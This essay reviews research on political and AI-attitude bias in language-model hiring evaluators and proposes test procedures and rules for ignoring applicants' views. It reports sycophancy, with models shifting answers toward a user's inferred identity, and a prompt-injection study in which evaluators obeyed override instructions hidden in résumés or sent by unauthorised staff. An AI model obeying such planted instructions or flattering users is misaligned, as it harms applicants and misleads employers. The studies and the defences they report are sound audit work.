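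AI companies run similar audits. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a set of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question written from different political perspectives. According to The Decoder, GPT-5 generally stayed neutral when the question was balanced or only slightly partisan. Emotionally charged questions more often led it to express personal opinions, frame an issue from one side or amplify the user's rhetoric. Strongly liberal questions produced more bias than strongly conservative ones. OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced political bias by 30%, according to the title of Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias — but is 30% enough?*

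Anthropic tests models for political bias by giving them pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives and checking whether they respond differently. Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The first three scores are too close for their order to mean much, especially because the scores depend on which model does the grading. Anthropic used Claude as the grader and then had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Anthropic also acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure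 it, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

### How answers change with the user's politics

Models often adjust their answers to suit the person asking, a tendency called sycophancy. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated two possible causes, what users say they believe and what kind of person they appear to be. They wrote 450 political dilemmas, each with a short factual news item that gave both sides some support, and asked 13 models to comment. Each prompt included an opinion, a description of the user's political type, both, or neither. A panel of three models, two of them among the 13, scored the comments from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

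The researchers measured a model's susceptibility as the difference between two shifts:

susceptibility = shift after a right-leaning cue − shift after a left-leaning cue.

When the user was described but had expressed no opinion, all 13 models moved towards the position they associated with that type of person. Kimi-K2.5 had a susceptibility of 15.8 to identity but −5.2 to opinions, so it tended to move away from what the user said. Llama-3.3-70B was more susceptible to opinions (10.3) than to identity (4.6). The models most affected by identity tended to be the least affected by opinions (a rank correlation of −0.76).

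A user's identity could outweigh their stated opinion. When a user described as a committed conservative argued for a left-leaning policy, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B both moved about 7 points to the right. Fu and colleagues advise caution about the exact size of such effects, because the scoring models agreed less when prompts contained both an identity and an opinion.

Sycophancy also complicates audits of what models say. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models standard political questionnaires and changed only how the person asking described themselves. On the 500 survey questions that most divided the parties, the models were closer to Democrats on 70% to 77% when the prompt didn't identify the asker. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. It rose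 only to between 85% and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the models had already inferred who was asking. When they asked the models to describe the unidentified person, 94% of the answers described a researcher, pollster or academic. About 75% of the time, the models also answered that this person wanted to hear the answer Democrats prefer. Part of what auditors measure may therefore be the model's inference about the auditor, although a model's account of its own reasons can be wrong, and the models still leaned left in ordinary conditions.

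In hiring, the employer writes the prompt, so an evaluator may adapt to the employer's politics rather than the applicant's. If the hospital's prompt includes a paragraph from its careers page about embracing AI, the model could infer that the hospital wants enthusiasts and mark applicant B down for insisting on human decisions. A prompt from a union that campaigns against automation could have the opposite effect. In an AI interview, the applicant talks to the model directly, so sycophancy might instead help applicants who state their opinions confidently. These are inferences, since neither experiment involved scoring people.

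### How models rate people and their work

The clearest audit of party bias in hiring is *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Veldanda, Grob and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 334 résumés for jobs in information technology, teaching and construction from the same collection that Mao and colleagues later used. They added a sentence saying that the applicant was proud to support either the Democratic or the Republican Party through volunteer work, then asked each model whether the résumé was appropriate for its job category.

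They compared the models' success at recognising suitable applicants:

gap = share of suitable Democrats accepted − share of suitable Republicans accepted.

For teaching jobs, GPT-3.5's acceptance rate was 30 percentage points higher for suitable Democrats than for equally suitable Republicans. It showed no political bias for the other two kinds of job. An early version of Claude also favoured Democrats, while Google's Bard treated the parties about equally. None of the three showed a detectable bias by race or sex, so an audit limited to those traits would have missed the political bias.

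The political bias largely disappeared when a model first summarised the résumés and then judged the summaries. GPT-3.5's summaries usually left out the political sentence, but Veldanda and colleagues found little bias even when the summary kept it. They suggest that the shorter text made it easier for the model to focus on relevant information.

These models are now obsolete, and later ones may behave differently. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the applicants' names, and found that the direction of racial bias had reversed between generations of models. A preference for Democrats could also have reversed or vanished.

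There is little research on political affiliation in hiring. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reviews earlier work on hiring bias and cites only one study on political affiliation, the 2023 audit. Audits of grading and university admissions that vary an applicant's politics are at least as hard to find.

The closest large experiment concerns written statements and their authors' nationality. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 subjects, including vaccination and the war in Ukraine. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no author, while the others named a person, someone from a particular country or an AI model.

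When no author was given, average agreement was above 90%, whichever model had written the statement. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered the ratings from all four models. The effect was largest for DeepSeek's model, which is Chinese. Its agreement fell by about 6 points overall and by 24 points on politics and international relations. In one case, it rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was simply "a person" and 0% when the author was Chinese. Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China.

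The model was therefore penalising people for opinions it didn't associate with their nationality. If evaluators associate software engineers with liking AI, a sceptical engineer might lose more marks than a sceptical poet. But Germani and Spitale asked for agreement, not a judgement of quality, and a fair evaluator can give a high mark to an essay it disagrees with. They also varied nationality instead of political opinion.

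### How people judge political opponents

People can be heavily biased by party too. In *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines* (2015), the political scientists Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood asked roughly 1,000 Americans to choose which of two high-school students should get a scholarship. The students' résumés showed their grades and, in one part of the experiment, whether they had led a club for young Democrats or young Republicans.

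When two students were equally qualified, about 80% of partisans chose the one from their own party. Democrats chose a Republican with better grades only about 30% of the time, and Republicans chose a Democrat with better grades only about 15% of the time.

Party labels can also change how people read a text. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) describes an Austrian experiment in which ten people classified 200 statements about immigration, with randomly assigned party labels. They were more likely to rate a statement as positive when it had the Green Party's label, and as negative when it had the far-right Freedom Party's. Labels from the two centrist parties made no difference.

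An 80–20 split is a signed preference score of 60, which is within the range Mao and colleagues found for models' preference for trusting over sceptical versions of the same person's résumé. But the scholarship judges chose between two different students, and models' scores were below 20 when they compared different people.

But human biases can partly cancel out. If half of all recruiters are Democrats and half are Republicans, and each group chooses its own side 80% of the time, a Republican's chance against an equally qualified Democrat is

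0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%.

If every employer used one model that chose the Democrat 55% of the time, the Republican's chance would be 45% everywhere. A small bias in a widely used model can therefore harm one group more than large biases that point in different directions. In practice, opposing biases only partly cancel out, since some industries and towns lean heavily towards one party.

### Why a neutral model can still favour one side

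A model can discuss an issue neutrally and still favour people on one side of it. GPT-4o-mini seems to do this with AI. In the audit by Röttger and colleagues, "the societal impact of AI" was one of the five issues on which its writing was most consistently neutral. Yet when Mao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to screen résumés, it preferred the version expressing trust in AI to the sceptical one, with a score of 50.70.

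One reason is that a neutral essay can include both sides, but a screener asked to name the stronger candidate has to pick one. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* with questions people disagree on, such as moral dilemmas, political controversies and whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Five models first answered the questions and could call them debatable. They then judged pairs of short arguments for opposite answers and could declare a tie.

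All five models were less neutral when they judged pairs of arguments than when they answered directly. When they scored each argument separately, they again took sides more often on political controversies and matters of taste, but were more neutral about ambiguous language. Scoring arguments separately might therefore reduce some biases without removing them.

One argument may have been better, in which case choosing it would be fair. The models did take reasoning and presentation into account. But in a further test where models debated each other, a judge's tendency to declare ties stayed about the same whichever models were debating. This suggests that the tendency came from the judge and depended little on the quality of the arguments.

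Company audits mostly measure a different skill from the one an evaluator needs. Anthropic's test measures whether a model helps conservatives and progressives equally well with their requests, while a fair evaluator has to give their equally good applications equal scores. Training could make a model's help more even-handed without affecting how it scores people. If a vendor tells the hospital that its model is 94% even-handed, the hospital still doesn't know how the model would score applicant D's campaigning.

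### How the prompt can change the result

Auditors can also get different answers from the same model by writing their prompts differently. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) compared prompts made by inserting a topic into a fixed sentence, as in IssueBench, with more natural prompts written by a model. Each method produced 2,700 prompts on six topics. Three other models scored the answers from −2 to +2, with zero as neutral.

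When neutral prompts asked GPT 5.4 mini for information about climate change, its average score was −1.63 with the fixed sentences and −0.39 with the natural ones, where a negative score meant leaning towards urgent action. The fixed wording asked about climate change and "the appropriate policy response", and the model apparently responded as if this implied that the problem was serious. Across all the neutral prompts, the answers were on average 0.48 points from neutral with the fixed sentences, but only 0.07 with the natural ones. An auditor using only the fixed sentences would have concluded that the model was much more opinionated than it appeared with the natural ones.

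Extra details in a hiring prompt can also bring out a bias that a simpler test misses. Karvonen and Marks found that models showed little racial or gender bias in a simple hiring task after being told not to discriminate. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, differences in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants. The prompts still included the instructions against discrimination. The hospital's evaluator could therefore show bias when given the hospital's real advertisement, even if it had passed a test that used only a job title.

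### What the US government requires

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that told agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under the first, truth-seeking, models should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, ideological neutrality, they should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour dogmas such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

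In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling agencies to put the principles into their contracts and to obtain documents from vendors, such as acceptable-use policies and descriptions of the models. Agencies must also give users a way to report output that breaks the principles. Fortune wrote that AI companies have to deal with these rules just as complaints about bias could become a serious business risk.

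The order mainly concerns model output. A score is a form of output, so a vendor that deliberately built an evaluator to mark down Republicans would probably break the neutrality principle. But the ban covers intentional choices by developers, and a model can learn to penalise AI sceptics without anyone intending it. The order also barely addresses how agencies use models. Even if ChatGPT had answered every question accurately and neutrally when DOGE staff asked it which grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion, cancelling the grants would still have been viewpoint discrimination. The order does not cover private employers, although they may benefit if companies sell them the same models.

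### What carries over to views about AI

The methods of political bias audits carry over best to views about AI. An auditor can replace a résumé's sentence about volunteering for a party with one about AI and change nothing else. GPT-4o-mini's results suggest that the difference between writing neutrally and judging neutrally also carries over. The problem of proxies appears to carry over too. Karvonen and Marks found that the colleges listed on otherwise anonymous résumés could make models racially biased.

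Doubts about AI are common in both American parties, so a model's preference for Democrats is almost useless for predicting how it will treat AI sceptics. The training companies use to reduce political bias may not reduce bias over views about AI. OpenAI took its audit topics from party platforms and cultural disputes, so its audit could miss a disagreement that doesn't follow party lines.

Chalkidis did include AI adoption as a topic. With neutral prompts, GPT 5.4 mini stayed close to neutral, whether the prompts were natural or used fixed sentences. When users seeking information revealed their own opinion, the model moved towards both enthusiasts and sceptics. It moved 1.00 point towards enthusiasts and 0.56 towards sceptics with natural prompts, but 0.28 towards enthusiasts and 1.29 towards sceptics with fixed sentences. An auditor could therefore have found that the model accommodated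 enthusiasts more or sceptics more, depending only on how the prompts were written.

A gap between groups is also harder to interpret when the groups differ in their views about AI. Supporting a party has no bearing on whether someone can teach, so a 30-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is almost certainly bias. But part of a gap between AI enthusiasts and sceptics could reflect a fair inference about their work. There is also no good human baseline, because nobody appears to have repeated the scholarship experiment with students who love or distrust AI. We therefore don't know whether replacing the AI evaluator with a recruiter would improve or worsen applicant B's chances.

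## How to write a list of attributes to ignore

An employer that wants its AI evaluator to ignore views about AI has to decide exactly what the evaluator should ignore. Names and dates of birth have their own fields on an application form, but a view about AI often shares a sentence with evidence of skill. The employer also has to choose whether to remove the listed information before the model receives it, tell the model to disregard it, or have the model score it separately. The limited evidence favours removal.

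### Whether anyone can specify neutrality

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel et al., 2025) argues that no AI system can be completely neutral about politics. Moderate views are a political position too, and refusing to take sides helps whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can fully verify neutrality, because the effects of a decision are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. A model's answers also vary, so it could be neutral on average but biased in a particular case.

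These arguments are mostly about a model's statements. An evaluator scoring payroll applicants doesn't need a position on AI, as long as it gives the same score whichever position an applicant takes. But the point about the stronger side still applies when a job is designed around a generative tool, because that design favours people who are happy to use it.

Fisher and colleagues think developers should still aim for neutrality. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight ways to approximate it. One of them, uniform neutrality, requires a system to respond to the same request in about the same way, whatever background information comes with it. For job applicants, this is close to the swap test, so an employer can use that test to measure how far its evaluator falls short.

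A different objection is that the swap test makes no sense for some attributes. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) summarises the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann's argument that attributes such as race are social constructs that affect seemingly neutral facts about a person. Changing only someone's recorded race therefore leaves out much of what race means. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, similarly argue that many social categories don't allow a coherent swap.

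The objection is weaker for views about AI, because people can change their minds about AI while keeping the same job, education and neighbourhood. But a change of view can still change how someone works. *PopResume* (2026), a method for testing résumé screeners, separates a trait's influence through job-relevant qualifications from its influence through proxies such as a name or address. By that reasoning, applicant B's doubts may affect the score if they make B better at catching errors, but not if they merely make B sound old-fashioned.

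### Separating views from skill and conduct

If a list mentions only "attitude to AI", the model has to decide what that includes. A better list names trust in AI, doubts about its abilities, fear of its dangers, moral objections to it, opinions of AI companies and beliefs about AI's moral status. It also covers people who express no view.

The next step is to state what still counts. An evaluator that ignores B's opinions about AI's errors and human responsibility can still consider B's statement, "I use AI for first drafts, but I check every figure myself." The hospital can then test how well B checks figures.

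Conduct needs its own rule. Applicant C's refusal to use generative AI should matter only for listed tasks that require it, and a person should decide whether C is entitled to an exemption.

### Who may approve an exception

Under the relevance test, some jobs justify an exception that counts a person's views about AI. Someone other than the person who writes the exception should also approve it, since a hiring manager who likes AI enthusiasts could easily persuade themselves that every job needs an enthusiast. The hospital could require its head of HR to approve each exception before applications open, and keep a record of the reason.

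The evaluator must also distinguish an approved exception from an ordinary request. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) distinguishes between applying a screening rule and waiving it. A recruiter may have no right to ask the model to overlook a missing qualification, while an administrator may have that authority. A system that refused both would block valid exceptions, including religious ones.

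In their tests with four models, evaluators without special safeguards complied with about 65% of override requests from unauthorised staff and about 96% of requests that applicants had hidden in their résumés. The researchers then marked off the résumé from the instructions and had the software, rather than the person asking, specify each user's permissions. This could reduce compliance to 1% for staff and below 6% for résumés, although the safeguards worked better with some models than others. A note from an applicant or a recruiter that "the hospital has approved an exception for AI enthusiasts" should therefore have no authority.

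### Proxies

A former employer, a publication or a membership might reveal Applicant D's campaign for a halt to frontier AI, even if D's cover letter never mentions it. Research on race and gender suggests that models readily make such inferences. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) took 100 invented résumés for jobs in Singapore, added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with different groups, and tested 18 models. From these details alone, models identified the intended ethnicity and gender, scoring above 0.9 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy. The details also skewed hiring outcomes in favour of Chinese and white men.

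A single kind of information can account for most of what a résumé reveals about an attribute. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.972 for identifying ethnicity when résumés included every added detail. Removing hobbies, volunteering and activities made little difference, but removing languages as well lowered the score to 0.130. The researchers chose stereotypical details, so ordinary résumés probably reveal less. Still, an employer might remove much of the information about applicants' views on AI by redacting a few fields, such as publications and memberships.

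Other clues are too subtle and too numerous to list. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had models write German résumés from the same 30 profiles under male and female names, then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple classifier could still reliably tell which résumés the models had written for women, because the models had chosen slightly different gender-neutral words. Ethnicity was much harder to recover. An AI sceptic who writes "verified by hand" where others write "streamlined" might be recognisable in the same way.

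Deleting every proxy would also remove useful evidence. If D ran the payroll for a campaign group for four years, deleting the job would leave a four-year gap in D's work history. The hospital could instead replace the group's name with "a non-profit organisation with 30 staff" and keep the description of the work. The rule should forbid the evaluator from using the job to infer D's views but let it count the payroll experience.

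### Telling the model to ignore a view

The easiest way to apply a list is to put it in the prompt. Mao and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, telling it to "disregard any expressed enthusiasm, flattery, or skepticism" about AI unless it was a specific technical skill the job required. They also tried separate scoring. The table compares the results as preference scores, where a positive score favours the version named first.

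| Comparison | No remedy | Instruction | Separate scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting v. neutral | 36.58 | −41.70 | −11.30 |
| Trusting v. silent | 81.10 | 4.42 | 13.60 |
| Neutral v. silent | 81.28 | 74.20 | 50.00 |
| Trusting v. sceptical | 80.74 | 58.84 | 54.24 |
| Neutral v. sceptical | 79.16 | 92.22 | 78.06 |
| Silent v. sceptical | 12.90 | 81.62 | 63.08 |

The instruction almost eliminated the preference for trusting candidates over silent ones. But it reversed the preference for trusting over neutral candidates, and greatly increased the silent candidate's lead over the sceptic. With the instruction, both candidates with strong opinions did worse against the neutral and silent candidates. GPT-4o seems to have treated having an opinion about AI as a fault instead of ignoring it. An applicant under this rule would do best to say nothing about their views on AI, an incentive that neutrality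 should remove.

Gemini-3-Flash overcorrected too. It already preferred the neutral candidate to the trusting one, and the instruction moved that score from −34.46 to −79.46. Its preference for the silent candidate over the sceptic rose from 58.30 to 86.58. But its preference for the trusting candidate over the sceptic fell from 55.66 to 17.80, so an employer that tested only that comparison might think the instruction had worked.

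*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) found a similar problem with instructions about race and gender. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. Each decision came in eight versions that varied the person's race and gender, and one version that mentioned neither. The researchers could therefore compare a model's decisions when it was told to ignore race and gender with its decisions when it didn't know them.

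They measured each answer by the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". Without any instruction, GPT-4.1's answers differed from its blind answers by 3.85 on average. Telling it to ignore race and gender increased the difference to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided without knowing them increased it to 9.24. The instructions somewhat reduced the average bias between groups, and part of the difference was a general shift towards "yes", which might not change a ranking. But the model could not work out what it would have answered without the information.

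Christian and Mazor also had the models take sides in disputes between a user and someone else. GPT-4.1 favoured the user by 9.34 on the same kind of scale. When told not to be biased in the user's favour, it favoured the other person by 5.94. This reversal resembles GPT-4o's change of preference between trusting and neutral candidates.

Naming more attributes in the prompt may not help. Karvonen and Marks found four instructions against bias unreliable in realistic hiring prompts, and all four named political orientation as well as race and gender. They measured only racial and gender bias, so their results don't show whether naming politics reduced political bias. An instruction about politics also might not cover B's doubts about payroll software.

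### Scoring the attitude separately

Separate scoring gives the evaluator somewhere to record a view without counting it. In the version that Mao and colleagues designed, the model gives each candidate marks from 0 to 10 for skills, impact, professionalism and attitude to AI. The total leaves out the attitude:

total = (skills + impact + professionalism) / 3.

If two candidates tie, the one with more marks for skills wins, and then the one with more for impact.

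This worked well for candidates who trust AI. GPT-4o's preference for the trusting candidate over the silent one fell from 81.10 to 13.60. It did not show the large reversal that the instruction caused in the comparison with the neutral candidate. But the silent candidate's lead over the sceptic rose from 12.90 to 63.08. Gemini-3-Flash showed a similar pattern, with that lead rising from 58.30 to 80.38.

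Mao and colleagues suggest that this happened because caution about AI is partly a skill, so scoring attitudes separately could remove credit for the sceptic's ability to supervise AI along with the opinion. The form makes this more likely because it excludes AI competence from the skills mark. The model is supposed to record that competence under "AI Skills", but the form has no field with that name, so it can only go in the attitude field, which doesn't count.

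The other results fit this explanation. Without a remedy, GPT-4o's credit for mentioning AI nearly cancelled out its penalty for doubting it. Separate scoring reduced the credit, since the neutral candidate's lead over the silent one fell from 81.28 to 50.00. It barely reduced the penalty, since the neutral candidate's lead over the sceptic fell from 79.16 to 78.06. The sceptic therefore had less credit to offset nearly the same penalty.

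But lost credit can't explain everything. The silent candidate shows no skill at supervising AI either, so removing that credit should have left the two about level. The silent version may have gained marks for its emphasis on communication and reliability. Or GPT-4o may have given the sceptic lower marks for skills, impact or professionalism because of the doubts.

Teachers call this second possibility the halo effect, in which an impression of one quality affects the marks for others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in 12 AI systems that marked essays on several criteria. After adjustment for real differences between essays, the correlation between marks averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Human markers were often just as bad. On two other sets of essays, no AI system showed a stronger halo effect than the worse of two human markers.

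*Curse of Knowledge* (2025) also found that AI judges tend to give similar marks on different criteria, even when the work is clearly weaker on some of them. Judging each criterion independently can reduce the problem, but it requires more runs. The hospital would score payroll skill in one run and record B's attitude in another. B's opinion could still affect the skill score if the model reads it during the first run.

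### Removing the view

An evaluator can't react to a view it never sees. In an experiment on race and gender, Christian and Mazor let two models each consult a fresh copy of itself that had received only a redacted description of the person. When the researchers supplied the copy's answer, both models usually followed it, and their decisions no longer showed significant bias for or against any group.

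The redaction has to happen before the model reads the description. In one test, GPT-4.1 read the full description first, then saw a redacted version in the same conversation and was told to consider only that version. Its answers were 7.25 away from the blind ones, further than with no instruction. The redaction also has to be thorough. When GPT-4.1 wrote its own redacted descriptions after being told to ignore race and gender, it never stated either, but a third still contained a gendered pronoun.

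Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, shows what can happen when removal is incomplete. He asked 20 models to choose between a man and a woman for benefits such as a promotion, a university place or a loan. Each pair appeared twice with the genders swapped, so that neither gender had better qualifications overall. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. When Rozado deleted the gender field but kept the names, they still chose her 54.1% of the time. The deletion removed only about a third of the bias:

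(56.4 − 54.1) / (56.4 − 50) ≈ 0.36.

Rozado thinks the names probably still revealed gender. By contrast, deleting the ethnicity field eliminated a very small ethnic bias, even though that experiment also kept the names. He recommends hiding names as well where possible, and monitoring each group's results in case other clues remain.

No experiment discussed here has tested removing views about AI. It would be harder than deleting a field, because a separate program would have to rewrite sentences like B's. That program could also be biased. It might keep A's "I automated expense claims" as a skill but delete B's "I check every figure" as an attitude. The hospital should give the program examples of both skills and attitudes, and check what it removes. If the program works, two applications that differ only in a stated view will be identical when the evaluator reads them.

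Karvonen and Marks tried removing information inside the model instead of from the résumé. A model represents what it reads as long lists of numbers called activations. They averaged the activations for texts about two groups, such as Black and white people. The difference between the averages gave a direction, *u*, along which the model represented race. They then adjusted each activation *v* as the model read a résumé:

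*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*.

The activation's position along the direction is ⟨*v*, *u*⟩, and the midpoint between the two groups is *b*. Because *u* has length 1, the adjusted activation is at *b* whichever group the person belongs to.

This reduced racial and gender bias to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually below 1 point. It worked even when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the direction using different texts. Most models lost little general ability, with scores on a broad test of knowledge falling by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. However, one model's acceptance rate in the realistic setting rose from about 54% to 67%, so an employer might need to reset its cut-off.

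The method requires access to a model's internals, which customers of closed models such as GPT-4o don't have. It might also work less well for views about AI, because people who express doubt about AI probably also write more about checking and responsibility. The direction for "doubt" could therefore include some of the skill that the hospital wants to measure. Removing that direction could then repeat the problem that Mao and colleagues suspect in separate scoring.

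For now, most employers would probably do best to use one program to remove views and record competence and conduct in plain terms, and another to score what remains. The first program then uses the written list to determine what to remove, and applicants and managers can read the list to learn the rule.

### Two model clauses

The hospital's clause for the payroll manager could read:

> Before scoring, remove statements of trust, doubt, fear or moral objection about AI, and opinions about AI companies or AI's moral status. Applicants must get the same score whether they praise AI, criticize it or say nothing about it. Keep descriptions of what the applicant has done, including using AI and checking its output. Count past employers, publications and memberships only for the payroll skill or experience they show, and never infer a view about AI from them. Use the planted-error test to measure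 how well applicants catch errors. Ask every applicant whether they will do the listed tasks that require generative AI. Leave any refusal out of the score and send it to the head of HR. Only the head of HR may approve an exception, in writing, before applications open.

The second clause is for a politician who wants an adviser to argue publicly for a halt to frontier AI:

> The payroll clause's rules on views and proxies apply, with one exception. Ask every applicant whether they support a halt to frontier AI, and give 10 of the 100 points to those who do. The adviser will have to defend this policy without a script, and a writing test cannot show whether they would keep defending it under pressure. Do not count an applicant's reasons for supporting or opposing a halt, or their views on other questions about AI. Score knowledge of AI and skill in public argument by the same tests for everyone.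 Send any refusal to do a listed task to the chief of staff. The chief of staff approved this exception and must review the exception before the post is next advertised.

The table shows how the two clauses treat the four applicants.

| Applicant | Payroll manager | Policy adviser |
|---|---|---|
| A: wants to automate the work | Ignore the enthusiasm and use the planted-error test | Give 10 points only if A supports a halt |
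| B: checks AI by hand, wants people to decide | Ignore the opinion and use the same test | Give 10 points only if B supports a halt |
| C: refuses generative AI | Score payroll skill and send the refusal to the head of HR | Test C's knowledge of AI, and give 10 points only if C supports a halt |
| D: uses AI, campaigns for a halt | Ignore the campaign but count any payroll experience | Give 10 points for supporting a halt, and test D's skill like everyone else's |

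A's enthusiasm and B's caution don't show whether either of them supports a halt. A might love payroll software and still fear much more powerful systems, and B might want people to approve every payment but see no reason to stop AI research. The adviser clause therefore includes a direct question to them about a halt.

The payroll clause needs to be applied carefully to C, who may be willing to find errors in figures that an AI produced but not to type questions into a chatbot. The hospital can give every applicant a spreadsheet containing the planted errors, to test how well they check figures without requiring them to use generative AI.

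The exception for the adviser deliberately favours one side, but it is limited to 10 points, so the rest of the application still matters. If D scores 70 on the rest of the application and an opponent of a halt scores 85, the opponent wins by 5 points even if D gets all 10 points. A politician who wants faster AI development could use the same clause with the policy reversed.

### Three faulty clauses

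The instruction "Do not mark applicants down for criticising AI" is one-sided because it still lets evaluators give extra points for enthusiasm about AI. An instruction that protected only enthusiasts would also be one-sided.

The instruction "Ignore everything in the application about AI" is too broad. An evaluator who followed it would miss B's habit of checking figures, A's experience of automating expense claims and C's refusal to do part of the job. If the applicant were an auditor of AI systems, the evaluator could miss most of their relevant experience.

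"Ignore irrelevant opinions about technology" is too vague, because the evaluator could decide that B's doubts are relevant. The instruction that Mao and colleagues gave GPT-4o is vague in a similar way. It makes an exception for an attitude that is a required technical skill, but an attitude is not a technical skill, so it is unclear whether insisting on manual checks qualifies. The payroll clause avoids this problem by keeping the description of the checks and testing how well the applicant does them.

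## How to test whether an evaluator ignores them

Under the payroll clause, the hospital's evaluator must ignore applicant B's doubts about AI, but it might not. The hospital can check by running the swap test on invented applications. Social scientists have tested human employers in much the same way for at least fifty years.

### Experiments on human employers

In a correspondence experiment, researchers answer real job adverts as invented applicants and record who gets a reply. In the best-known example, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, some under distinctively white names and others under distinctively Black ones. Résumés with white names got 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, according to Gao and colleagues. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to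 108 large companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

The method is easier to use on a language model than on a recruiter. A recruiter who received the same résumé twice under two names would notice, so researchers have to vary the résumés and compare averages. A tester can give a model each version in a separate conversation, so that the first version doesn't affect the second answer, and then compare the two answers about the same application.

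In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues did this with real applications from 801 people who wanted to teach in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each, changing names, pronouns and other clues so that the applicant seemed to be a man or a woman from one of four racial groups. The eight models they tested generally rated women and minority applicants moderately higher than men and white applicants.

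The researchers also asked the models to identify each invented applicant's race and gender, and in most cases more than 90% of the answers matched what the researchers intended. Without this check, a finding of no bias might only mean that a model had missed the clues to race or gender. Someone testing for bias over views about AI can likewise ask the evaluator, in a separate conversation, whether the applicant trusts AI.

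### The procedure

Anyone with access to an evaluator could test it as follows.

1. Collect or invent applications for the job from people with a range of qualifications, including some who should be rejected. Write three versions of each: one that praises AI, one that criticises it and one that gives no opinion.
2. Ask people who don't know the purpose of the test to compare the versions. Rewrite or discard any pair in which they notice a difference other than the view.
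3. Write down which versions you will compare, how many pairs you will use and the largest preference you will accept as neutral.
4. Give the evaluator each pair in both orders, with a new conversation each time. Use the employer's own prompt, job advert and settings.
5. Count wins, losses and ties, then calculate the signed preference score and its margin of error.
6. Pass the evaluator only if the whole range of likely scores is within the limit.
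7. Repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the settings change.

For applicant B, every version could include "I use AI for first drafts, but I check every figure myself." The critical version would add "I doubt these tools will ever be safe to use without a person", and the version with praise would add "I expect these tools will soon be safe to use without a person." The third could add "I heard about this job from a former colleague", which keeps the length similar and shouldn't earn any marks.

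People need to check the pairs because rewriting often changes more than the tester intended. Mao and colleagues relied on the model that rewrote each introduction to check whether the new version expressed the right attitude. They recommend better controls to separate attitude to AI from innovation, professionalism and general positivity. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three models, found one systematic preference, for applicants who seemed more experienced, but most of it came from how the résumés had been built.

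If a model writes the applications, it should come from a different family than the evaluator. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* because a model may give higher scores to writing in its own style. They also include unqualified candidates, since a test with only strong ones would miss an evaluator that lets weak applicants through. An evaluator that rewards enthusiasm for AI could pass weak applicants who express it.

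The order of the two versions can matter more than anything in them. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between pairs of CVs for 70 professions. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, but they chose whichever candidate came first 63.5% of the time. If a tester always put the praise first, an evaluator with that habit and no opinion about AI would get a score of 27:

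63.5 − 36.5 = 27.

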